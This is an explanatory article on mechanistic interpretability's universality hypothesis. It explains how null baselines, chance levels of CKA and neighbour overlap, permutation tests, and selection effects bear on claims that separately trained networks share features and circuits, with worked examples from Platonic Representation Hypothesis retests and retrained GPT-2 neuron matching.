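# Null baselines and selection effects in claims that neural networks learn the same features and circuits

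## What universality claims say and what can make them look true

The universality hypothesis is the claim that neural networks develop the same internal parts even when trained separately. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers have reported many matches between networks, but two networks can look alike for reasons that have little to do with the hypothesis. They may have received the same inputs, the comparison method may give almost anything a high score, or the researcher may have shown only the cases that matched.

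### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights and passes on the results. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The weights start out random, and a number called the seed determines their starting values and often the order of the training data. A researcher who changes only the seed therefore gets a second network with the same design but a different course of training.

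A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes, and its activation is the value it takes on a particular input. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in GPT-2 that is active almost exactly when the preceding token (a word or piece of a word) contains a comma. Together, a layer's activations give a point in activation space, which has one dimension per neuron.

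A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in activation space or as a single neuron. Some features, such as "the last token had a comma", have their own neuron, but many do not. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no common property that explains all three.

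The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Give red, green and blue one arrow each in a flat plane, spread evenly like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. Three features now share two dimensions. If at most two of the colours are present at a time, each point of the plane has only one reading. If all three may be present, the scheme breaks down, and a dark red lands on the same point as a salmon pink. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small trained networks behave in much this way. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest when all five were usually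 present. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. (For large language models superposition is still a hypothesis, since mixed neurons can arise in other ways.)

If features lie along directions that don't correspond to single neurons, researchers can look for those directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. If an SAE is trained successfully on enough points from the colour plane, its dictionary will contain the three arrows. Each SAE has its own training run and seed, so comparing two language models through their SAEs involves four trained networks.

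A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues found that a car detector in InceptionV1 combines earlier window features at the top of its patch of the image with wheel features at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, which is another example of superposition.

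These definitions don't settle what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three answers and worked with the last, that a feature is a property to which any sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. The more serious problem here is that it makes features universal by definition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, instead require that a feature's activation predict some concept and causally affect the behaviour connected with it. A researcher can check both conditions inside a single network, so whether the feature also appears in a second network remains an empirical question.

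### The third speculative claim

The standard wording of the hypothesis, "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," comes from *Zoom In*, where it is the last of three claims that Olah and colleagues call speculative. The other two are that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits. Olah and colleagues modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. They point out that Schwann's third claim turned out to be badly wrong, and give this as a reason to state strong versions of ideas that may be false.

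They also called their evidence "anecdotal", since it came from a couple of low-level visual features, such as curve detectors, that they had seen in several image classifiers. This led them to suspect that the hypothesis was likely true, but they could not say whether those features were typical. They recognised that the correlations between neurons reported by earlier researchers could not settle the question, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would be active on many of the same photographs and yet be importantly different features. They wanted someone to characterise several features closely, show that those features and not mere correlates form in many models, and then show that the same weights connect them.

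The claim has since become more modest. As Barez and colleagues state it, models trained on *similar* tasks *tend* to develop similar representations *or* algorithms, to a degree that depends on size, architecture and data. They distinguish a weak form, in which networks converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns but may encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the representations themselves approach a shared standard. They think recurring features and circuits support the weak form, but that the strong form has less support and rests mostly on similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful and see a general trend towards similarity, but also acknowledge that nobody fully knows how far it extends and that the answer depends on the measure.

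Analyzing one circuit can take a research team months. If mechanisms recur across models, the results carry over, and Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could consult whenever they open a new network. If mechanisms do not recur, researchers have to start again with each new model. Olah and colleagues think the study of circuits could survive this, but would be confined to a handful of socially important models. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that if every model had different circuits, building automated tools would make more sense than detailed analysis by hand.

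### The same at what level, and across what change

Two networks can be "the same" in several senses, and Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- **Functional:** the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- **Algorithmic:** they reach those outputs by the same steps. Two networks that both sort strings correctly might use different sorting methods.
- **Representational:** they hold the same information inside, for instance the position of each word in the text.
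- **Implementation:** individual components do the same specialised job, as when each network has a neuron for French text.

Agreement at any of these levels is usually a matter of degree, but it can also be complete at one level and absent at the next. Elhage and colleagues give the example of multiplying a language model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) by a random invertible matrix, and multiplying the weights that read those embeddings by the inverse matrix. The two changes cancel, so the altered model gives the same output as the original on every input. The embeddings also carry the same information, since the inverse matrix recovers the originals. But their individual coordinates are completely different, so a researcher who compared the two models coordinate by coordinate would find no match.

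This trick works only where nothing in the architecture singles out individual coordinates. Where a layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, the neurons are fixed axes and can sensibly be compared one by one. Elsewhere, the two spaces have to be aligned before they are compared. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that the feature directions of networks trained from different seeds agree after a suitable rotation and disagree without it. That may well be right, but the freedom to choose a rotation also makes agreement easier to find, so the baseline score for unrelated networks has to be computed with the same freedom.

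Whether networks appear to have learned the same thing can depend on the level at which they are compared. Researchers had reported that small networks trained on identical data to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) learn quite disjoint circuits, which looked like a counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) instead compares the shape of the representations in such networks, finds them equivalent, and concludes that the hypothesis could still be true.

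A claim of universality also has to state what varied between the networks, whether the seed, the training data, the architecture, the scale or a smaller choice such as the optimiser. Gurnee and colleagues varied the seed when comparing retrained copies of GPT-2 because they took it to be the smallest change available, so the similarity they found would be a rough upper bound on similarity under larger changes. If features do not survive a new seed, one should not expect them to survive a new architecture, but surviving a new seed is only weak evidence that they would. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, criticises the literature for mostly treating universality as a single yes-or-no question, and finds that the answer depends on what is varied.

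### What a match score of 0.6 is worth

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two language models, A and B, share features when only the random seed differs. The researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on each model and picks a feature of model A that is active on French text. The researcher then runs both models on the same 1,500 sentences and correlates the French feature with each of 10,000 features from model B. The highest correlation, 0.6, is the feature's best-match score, which is the highest similarity between one unit and any unit of another network.

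A similarity score of 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, is close to meaningless on its own, because unrelated networks do not score zero. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call such scores "uninterpretable without a baseline". The null baseline is the score that the comparison would give if the claimed shared structure did not exist. One way to estimate it is a permutation null, which shuffles the sentences for model B, so that A's activation on one sentence is paired with B's activation on another, and then repeats the whole search. Shuffling removes any real correspondence, so the remaining score is due to chance.

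Chance cannot account for a correlation of 0.6 if the shuffled search gives 0.1, but it accounts for nearly all of it if the shuffled search gives 0.55. Both figures are plausible, depending on the number of sentences. The search keeps the highest of 10,000 correlations, which is much higher than a typical one even when all of them are due to chance. For normally distributed activations, the highest correlation among 10,000 unrelated candidates is about 0.1 with 1,500 sentences and about 0.55 with between 40 and 50 sentences.

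A shuffle, however, removes everything the two models have in common, including the fact that they read the same text. Suppose the researcher replaces model B with an untrained network that has the same architecture but random weights. French sentences contain different words from English ones, and even random weights preserve some of that difference, so the untrained network might well score 0.55 where the shuffle scored 0.1. Both baselines would be correct, but the trained models' 0.6 would be far above the shuffle and barely above the untrained network. The match would not be due to chance, but most of it could arise without training. Since the hypothesis is about what training produces, a better-than-chance score supports it less than it seems to.

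The top of the scale needs attention as well. Suppose the researcher trains a second autoencoder on model A itself, with a new seed, and looks for the French feature there. The best match is 0.65. This is the within-model ceiling, the agreement that the method reaches when it runs twice on the same network. A comparison with model B can hardly be expected to do better, so the missing 0.4 that looked like disagreement between the models is mostly unreliability in the autoencoder. One can put floor and ceiling together by asking how much of the available range the score covers:

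(score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

With a baseline of 0.1, this gives 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91 per cent. With a baseline of 0.55, it gives 0.05 / 0.10, or 50 per cent. Even that figure is imprecise, because the range is now only 0.1 wide and an error of 0.03 in the score would move the answer to 20 or 80 per cent.

Some studies account for both the score expected by chance and the highest score the method could show. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 image models and corrected their scores for chance. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, about 64 per cent of the median ceiling of 0.84. They estimated the ceiling by repeating the decomposition of a fixed model, and they note that retraining the models as well would probably lower it.

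Suppose a researcher publishes twelve features of model A, each with a convincing match in model B. Twelve matches would suggest that sharing is common if the researcher examined twenty features, but not if they examined 10,000, where the rate would be about one in 800. Without the number examined, the matches show that shared features exist but not how common they are.

Even a stated denominator can mislead if the twenty features were a special group. French text is easy to recognise and makes up a distinct part of the training data, so a feature for it may be more likely than most both to attract a researcher's attention and to form in every model. Choosing cases because they are familiar, interpretable or alike creates a selection effect that a permutation null does not correct. All twelve matches may be genuine, but it would be a mistake to generalise from them to other features. The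 curve detectors in *Zoom In* had the same limitation. Olah and colleagues did not report how many features they had looked for in other networks without success, though they acknowledged the limitation by calling their evidence anecdotal.

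## How similar unrelated networks look by chance

The similarity score that unrelated networks reach by chance depends mainly on how many candidates the researcher searches and how many independent ways those candidates can differ. For a simple search, one can calculate this score by hand.

### The best of 4,096 random directions

Suppose a researcher has two dictionaries, each with 4,096 directions in the same 512-dimensional space, and looks for the direction in the second that is closest to a given direction in the first. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 512 that is 0.044, so almost any single random pair looks unrelated.

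The best of 4,096 looks less unrelated. The probability that a random direction has a cosine above t with the chosen one is at most exp(−dt²/2). Among N candidates, the expected number above t is therefore at most N exp(−dt²/2), and this falls to one at

t = √(2 ln N / d)

The average of the highest cosine can't exceed this value. For N = 4,096 and d = 512, the bound is 0.18, and the highest cosine is typically about 0.16. That is between three and four standard deviations from zero, due only to the size of the search.

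The number of candidates has little effect because the bound depends on its logarithm. A million candidates would only raise the bound to 0.23. Counting all the comparisons matters more. If every direction in one dictionary is compared with every direction in the other, there are nearly 17 million pairs, and the bound for the best of them is 0.25. This is the multiple comparisons problem, in which the best result looks more impressive as the number of comparisons grows. A researcher who reports only the most convincing pair should compare it with 0.25, not 0.18.

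Either way, a match of 0.7 would be far beyond chance if the directions spread evenly over all 512 dimensions, but activations rarely do. If the directions all lie within the same 20 dimensions, the bound rises to 0.91, which is too loose to be of much use. The exact distribution of the cosine shows that the best match among unrelated directions would then typically be about 0.7.

Real activations don't stop neatly after 20 dimensions, so one needs a measure of effective dimension. A common choice is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the perpendicular directions of greatest spread, the ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ². It equals 512 if 512 directions have equal variance, and 20 if 20 directions share all of it. It can be very low in a wide layer: a single direction with half of the total variance keeps it below 4, however many other directions there are. For independent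 vectors with this spread, the average squared cosine is roughly one over the participation ratio, so the ratio can stand in for d in the formula. (This is a rule of thumb, and a poor one if a few directions dominate.)

The formula also applies to correlations, because the correlation between two units over n inputs is the cosine between their lists of n activations after each list's mean is subtracted. Here n replaces d, which is why 10,000 unrelated candidates gave a best correlation of only about 0.1 over 1,500 sentences. If the 1,500 sentences came from 20 repetitive documents, the effective number of inputs would be much smaller and the best correlation expected by chance would be much higher.

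The formula fails for sparse features. Suppose a feature is active on exactly one of the 1,500 sentences, and so is each of 10,000 candidates in another network. By chance, about seven candidates will be active on the same sentence as the feature and so have a correlation of 1 with it. The formula misses these matches because it assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A permutation null accounts for them because it uses the researcher's actual activations.

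### One number for a whole layer

Many studies compare entire layers instead of matching units. The researcher runs n inputs through both networks and records each layer as a table, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The most popular score is probably linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). After subtracting the mean of each column, one takes the covariance of every neuron in table X with every neuron in table Y, squares these numbers and adds them up. Dividing by the corresponding totals for each network with itself gives

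CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if one rotates either space, so nobody has to work out which neuron corresponds to which.

One might expect unrelated networks to score about 0, but Gröger and colleagues show why they don't. Take two tables of independent random numbers, with d_x and d_y uncorrelated neurons of unit variance. The true covariance between any neuron in one and any neuron in the other is zero. The covariance in a finite sample is not, and its expected square is 1/(n − 1). There are d_x d_y such pairs, and squaring prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling, so the expected total (the "cross-covariance energy") is

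d_x d_y / (n − 1)

The two terms in the denominator of CKA each grow like √d, where d is the network's width, so the score expected by chance is of order d/n for n inputs. Wider networks therefore score higher on the same set of inputs, even if they have nothing in common.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the average of CKA over all shuffles is exactly the square root of the product of the two participation ratios, divided by n − 1. For 1,024 neurons that vary independently and equally, measured on 1,024 inputs, this average is about 0.5. Two layers with an effective dimension of 20 would average only 0.02. Activations that vary in many directions relative to the number of inputs therefore inflate CKA, whereas the best match for a single direction is inflated when activations vary in few directions.

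This inflation also occurs when the networks do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two representations share a fixed amount of signal and the number of inputs stays the same, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true similarity. In their tests on two families of pretrained image models, using the same 1,024 images throughout, the score that a pair had to beat to count as better than chance rose with the combined width of the two layers (a correlation of 0.88).

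Network width doesn't affect how much nearest-neighbour overlap to expect by chance. For each of n inputs, the researcher lists the k other inputs whose activations are closest in network X, does the same in network Y, and computes the fraction that the two lists share. If the networks are unrelated, each neighbour in one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being in the other, so the expected overlap is also k/(n − 1). With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01. The formula doesn't include width because the measure uses only the order of the distances and the researcher chooses k.

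Other measures have different chance levels. For unrelated data, the average canonical correlation, which is computed from the best-correlated combinations of neurons in two layers, is highest when the number of neurons is about equal to the number of inputs. Representational similarity analysis, a rank correlation between the two networks' lists of pairwise distances, stays near zero for such data. A score of 0.3 could therefore be well above chance or no better than chance, depending on the measure.

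Using several measures can help if their chance levels depend on different things. Earlier work had used CKA to argue that image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs all learn much the same representation. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with three further measures, one of them based on nearest neighbours. On ImageNet, the photograph collection used in the original work, similarity rose with robustness on all of them. A chance level that depends on dimension can't explain the rise in the neighbour-based measure, so the trend on ImageNet is probably real. But the trend was much less consistent on two other image datasets, and the models' predictions did not converge.

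### Shuffling the search as well as the inputs

Researchers usually don't know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare all of them and report the highest score. With L_A layers in one network and L_B in the other, this is a maximum over M = L_A × L_B pairs. As with random directions, if the chance scores have mean μ and a spread of about σ, the expected maximum can be as high as μ plus a constant times σ√(log M). Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, which raises the highest score expected by chance. They also tend to be wider, so the effects of depth and width usually occur together.

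To isolate the effect of depth, Gröger and colleagues built pairs of fake models whose layers were independent random numbers. The highest CKA between a layer of one model and a layer of the other was systematically higher for 128-layer models than for 2-layer models.

Their correction is a permutation null applied to the whole procedure, and it works like this:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum.
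2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for model B, using the same shuffle in all of its layers.
3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers, and again keep the maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Sort the shuffled maxima together with the real one, and take the score 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and τ is the 191st from the bottom.
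6. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the real maximum doesn't exceed τ.

The last step is to rescale the score as described earlier, with a perfect score as the ceiling and a high score from the chance distribution, rather than its average, as the floor. One can also compute a p-value by adding one to the number of shuffled maxima that equal or exceed the real maximum, then dividing by the number of shuffles plus one.

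People are likely to skip step 3. Suppose a researcher instead shuffles the inputs only for the highest-scoring pair of layers, and finds that its score beats 95 per cent of the shuffles. That would be a fair test if the researcher had chosen the pair in advance. But with 100 independent pairs to choose from, the probability that at least one would pass by chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Because the reported score is the highest across all pairs, the baseline must also use the highest score across all pairs in each shuffle. Correcting each pair first and then taking the maximum doesn't solve the problem. In the experiment with fake models, scores corrected this way still rose with depth.

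It also matters that all layers get the same shuffle, because neighbouring layers in a real network have similar activations, so 100 layer pairs amount to far fewer than 100 independent attempts. A common shuffle preserves the similarity between layers and removes only their correspondence with the other network.

The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several sentences from each document, shuffling them individually breaks up the groups and gives the wrong chance level. The researcher has to shuffle whole groups or shuffle within them.

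### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis retested

The best-known claim of convergence between networks is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. As evidence, Huh et al. reported that larger vision and language models "measure distance between datapoints in a more and more alike way". This claim is about whole representations, but it is often the background to claims about individual features or circuits.

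Larger models are also wider and deeper, which raises the chance level. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the same kind of data, 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. They ran the images through 17 vision models and the captions through 12 language models, giving 204 pairs. For each pair they took the highest score over all layers. They then correlated these scores with the language models' capability, before and after calibration.

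| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for sample size | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation; 48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

They conclude that the global trend largely disappears while the local one survives. They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. The networks also don't seem to converge on how close the neighbours are. A version of CKA tuned to exact distances between very close points gave raw scores near 1.0, but calibration reduced them to about zero.

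"Largely" is the right word, since a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. All 204 pairs exceeded the shuffled baseline at the 5 per cent level on both the global and local measures, so the result does not show that the global similarity was an illusion. Calibration instead weakened the evidence that similarity grows with capability. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, suggests that the apparent alignment may partly reflect a growing space of spurious correlations. This is a fairer comment on the growth than on the alignment itself.

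### Is the global trend really gone?

Shi and colleagues give the most direct defence of global convergence, arguing that the calibration can erase a real trend. The chance level of CKA varies between layers because their effective dimension does. If every shuffle takes the maximum over layers, the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that produced the real maximum.

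Suppose a small model scores 0.40 and the highest chance level in any of its layers is 0.10. Its calibrated score is 0.30 / 0.90, or 0.33. A larger model scores 0.50, but one of its layers has a chance level of 0.30. Its calibrated score is 0.20 / 0.70, or 0.29, so it now appears less aligned than the smaller model. If the larger model's best-matching layers had a chance level of only 0.10, calibrating those layers alone would have given 0.44.

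Some of the rise in measured similarity with model size seems to come from a rising chance level. Shi and colleagues measured how consistently CKA rises with model size in four families of language models, before and after calibration, on a scale from −1 to 1. Calibration lowered the trend from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA, and from 0.68 to −0.85 for the first LLaMA models. For Pythia, where the raw scores grew faster than the chance level, the trend fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

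This is a good objection to the claim that the trend has disappeared, but it is not strong evidence that the trend exists. Two of the families have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to reach statistical significance. Correcting each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA trend, which Shi and colleagues had predicted would not happen. They also report that a version of CKA with a chance level of zero in every layer hardly changes under calibration, whereas the corresponding correlation in the retest fell from 0.65 to −0.01. This may be because the two groups calculate trends differently. The effect of preprocessing is more worrying. With the original recipe, which clips extreme activations, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the chance level. Without the clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92.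 A permutation null can't detect this problem, because similarity may be well above chance both with and without clipping.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) accept the calibration but dispute the division into local and global. For each model, they connected the 1,024 inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins all the points, and then counted the links that two models' trees shared. This overlap remained after calibration in all 204 pairs and generally grew with model size. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree closely, less than 6 per cent of the calibrated score remained, and the same was true of neighbour overlap. They therefore think that models converge on which inputs are related, at every scale, but not on the distances between them.

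A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by the trees of vision and language models. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures neighbour overlap, which would also explain why the two correlated at 0.968 in the original study. In nearly all pairs of models, the trees shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but there was no established trend with model size.

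Neighbour overlap can also mislead when the collection is small. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that among only 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are often not very near, so two models may agree on them simply because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap of ten neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of at least 0.35 on the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always one per cent of the collection. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

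Chance does not explain the drop. With 15 million inputs, the chance level for ten neighbours is less than one in a million, so an overlap of 0.008 is thousands of times higher than chance, even though it is less than one per cent. A permutation null can show that two networks share something, but not whether they share much. Judging that requires comparing the score with the top of the scale, which here is the overlap between two models of the same kind.

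The trend also may not continue in newer models. The retest used the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are now old. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that newer models that do better on reasoning benchmarks no longer align better with vision models. The old trend partly held on benchmarks closer to predicting text.

### A ladder of baselines

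All the calibrated scores above use the same baseline, which is shuffled inputs. It is the weakest of four that a researcher can use, and each of the others leaves more of the innocent resemblance between two networks in place:

1. **Shuffled inputs.** A score that beats this baseline is not due to chance, to the width of the layers or to the size of the search, provided that the researcher repeats the whole search in every shuffle.
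2. **Rotated basis.** The researcher applies a random rotation to B's activations and then matches A's neurons with the new coordinates. The rotation keeps all the information in B and all the distances between inputs, and scrambles only the individual neurons. If the real neurons match better, the match is not just a sign that B holds the same information somewhere in the layer.
3. **Input only.** The researcher matches A's units with simple properties of the data, such as the brightness of a patch of an image or the presence of a particular word, without using a second network at all. A match between networks that beats this one is not merely a surface property of the input that both pass along.
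4. **Untrained network.** Here B has random weights, so the baseline includes whatever the architecture does to the input before any learning. A score that beats it depends on training.

Beating shuffled inputs shows only that both networks respond to the same inputs. For example, the feature for French text would correlate far better with another network's unit for the letter "é" than with any shuffle, because French sentences contain that letter and English ones mostly don't, even though the two features are different. More shuffles would only make the p-value smaller, but a count of the letter "é", made without any network, would reveal the problem by correlating with the French feature about as well as the unit does.

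The order is rough. The rotated basis makes sense only for claims about individual neurons, since CKA and neighbour overlap don't change under rotation. Gurnee and colleagues used it for the neurons of retrained GPT-2 models. A match can beat an untrained network but fail against a rotated basis if training produces the same information in both networks but spreads it over different neurons. An untrained network may also be easier to beat than a well-chosen property of the input, because random weights may blur the property that matters.

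Comparisons on real data may need a stronger baseline than shuffling. Gröger and colleagues passed the same inputs through two unrelated random networks and found that raw CKA rose with width, while CKA calibrated by shuffling stayed at zero. Shuffling was enough in that experiment, but the inputs were random noise, with no groups or repeated patterns for the networks to preserve. Photographs and sentences fall into groups, and a random projection into enough dimensions roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so two random networks could score above the shuffled baseline on such data without having learned anything. How far above depends on the data and the architecture, so researchers have to measure it in each case.

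## Matching single neurons between retrained copies of a network

Neurons are the easiest parts of two networks to compare. Researchers don't have to train a dictionary or choose a rotation first, and a neuron compared with itself scores exactly 1, because a network always gives the same activations for the same input. Sparse autoencoders lack this advantage because their dictionaries vary between training runs. Researchers matching neurons still have to decide whether several neurons may share one match, and what score to expect if individual neurons don't correspond.

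### Free and one-to-one matching

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, made the first systematic attempt to match single neurons between retrained copies of a network. They trained four copies of an image classifier from different random seeds, and each classified between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent of the test photographs correctly. The classifier begins with five convolutional layers, in which each unit applies one small filter at every position in the image. Li and colleagues ran the same photographs through two copies and correlated the activations of every unit in one copy with those of every unit in the same layer of the other.

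They then paired the units in two ways. In free matching, each unit in network A gets the unit in network B it correlates with most, even if other units have the same partner. In one-to-one matching, no two units may share a partner, and an algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total correlation. The total under free matching can never be lower than under one-to-one matching, because free matching also allows every one-to-one assignment.

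Free matching, which lets several units share a partner, overstates the similarity between networks that use different numbers of units for the same job. Suppose A and B have 100 units each, and 40 of A's units are near-copies of one horizontal-edge detector, while B has a single such detector. Free matching from A to B pairs all 40 with that detector, so at least 40 per cent of A's units seem to have a close counterpart. In the other direction, the detector accounts for only one of B's 100 units. One-to-one matching counts one such pair in both directions.

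One-to-one matching can also be too strict. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six units to cover the variation in human faces and another that covers the same variation with five. Five pairs form, and the sixth unit is matched with an almost unrelated one, even though both networks cover the same variation. One-to-one matching also still needs a baseline, because the algorithm picks the best of an enormous number of assignments.

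In the first layer, the two methods chose the same partner for most units. The free-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The share of units with no match above 0.5 was 17, 37, 63, 92 and 75 per cent in layers one to five. The number of candidates can't explain why matches got worse from the first layer to the fourth, because the first has 96 units and the fourth has 384, and having more candidates makes a high best match easier to find.

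A unit without a partner may still correspond to a combination of units in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each unit of one network from the units of the other, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. The map used an average of 4.7 units per prediction in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, and was nearly as accurate as a map trained without the penalty. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but not the individual axes within them.

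Only the first two layers support this conclusion. In the other three, the map predicted poorly even without a penalty, for reasons Li and colleagues said they did not fully understand. In the fourth layer, its error was 0.478 without a penalty and 0.488 with the heaviest one, which presumably left the map with almost nothing to predict from. The later layers could really differ between networks, or the map could just have been badly trained.

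Li and colleagues also didn't compute a null baseline. They used so many photographs and positions that sampling noise is a minor concern. But first-layer filters work directly on pixels, and small patches of photographs vary mostly along a few directions because neighbouring pixels are so alike. Even unrelated filters might therefore correlate quite well, so it is hard to judge how meaningful it is that 83 per cent of first-layer units had a match above 0.5. The 8 per cent in the fourth layer is easier to interpret, since subtracting a baseline could only lower it.

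### Five retrained GPT-2 models

Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to language models and added a baseline. They used five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium; the copies of each size differed only in their random seeds. They recorded the activations of the neurons in each model's feed-forward layers on 100 million tokens of text. GPT-2 medium has 24 such layers with 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in total. To allow for matches between different layers, they correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in each of the other four, almost ten billion pairs per comparison.

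They then scored each neuron of model A as follows:

1. Find its highest correlation with any neuron of model B.
2. Multiply the activations in each layer of B by a random matrix. This is roughly a rotation, and turns each layer's 4,096 neurons into 4,096 random mixtures of them.
3. Find the neuron's highest correlation with any of these mixtures, and subtract it from the result of step 1.
4. Repeat with models C, D and E, and average the four differences.

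The result is the neuron's excess correlation. For neuron i,

excess(i) = mean over models m of [ max ρ(i, j) − max ρ(i, j′) ]

where ρ is the correlation, j runs over the neurons of model m, and j′ runs over the random mixtures. Both maxima cover the same number of candidates, so the size of the search doesn't favour the real neurons. Both also use free matching.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons were universal, which is 1.27 per cent, although their paper gives 1.23. The share was 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160m, a small model from another family, and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small.

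It is unclear why the models differ. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160m has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons. The two models differ in their training text, in how they encode word position and in whether training used dropout (randomly switching off some values), and any of these might matter. The share of universal neurons therefore depends on which model one retrains, even when the retrained copies differ only in their seeds.

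The matches are unlikely to be due to chance. A universal neuron's best correlation varied little across the four other models, with an average gap of only 0.105 between the highest and the lowest. A neuron that recurred in one retrained copy thus usually recurred in all of them. The best matches also tended to be at a similar depth, even though the search covered every layer.

### What the rotated layers control for

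Sampling noise has almost no effect here. For 98,304 unrelated candidates and 100 million tokens, the formula for the best match expected by chance gives √(2 ln 98,304 / 100,000,000), or about 0.0005. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, but even counting each 512-token stretch of text as a single input raises the figure to only about 0.01.

The best matches among the random mixtures were far higher than that, so they must reflect something the models share through their inputs, since all of them process the same text. If a few broad properties, such as a token's position or whether it is a common word, affect many neurons in a layer, they also affect most random mixtures of those neurons. A neuron that follows one of these properties will then correlate with a mixture even if no single neuron in the other model has the same function.

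Subtracting this baseline tests whether a single neuron in the other model matches better than any of the mixtures. A large excess means that one does, and so that training tends to put this property on a neuron of its own. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons clearly show such an excess.

The baseline does not test whether matched neurons share more than a surface property of the text. The most common universal neurons are what Gurnee and colleagues call unigram neurons, which are active almost exactly when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Two such neurons for the same word will correlate strongly and easily exceed the baseline, but a simple marker for that word, computed without any network, would match just as well. Two models giving the same word its own neuron may still be informative, though much less so than if they shared an abstract concept. Gurnee and colleagues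 also did not compare their models with an untrained one, so the excess over the baseline alone doesn't show how much of the match depends on training.

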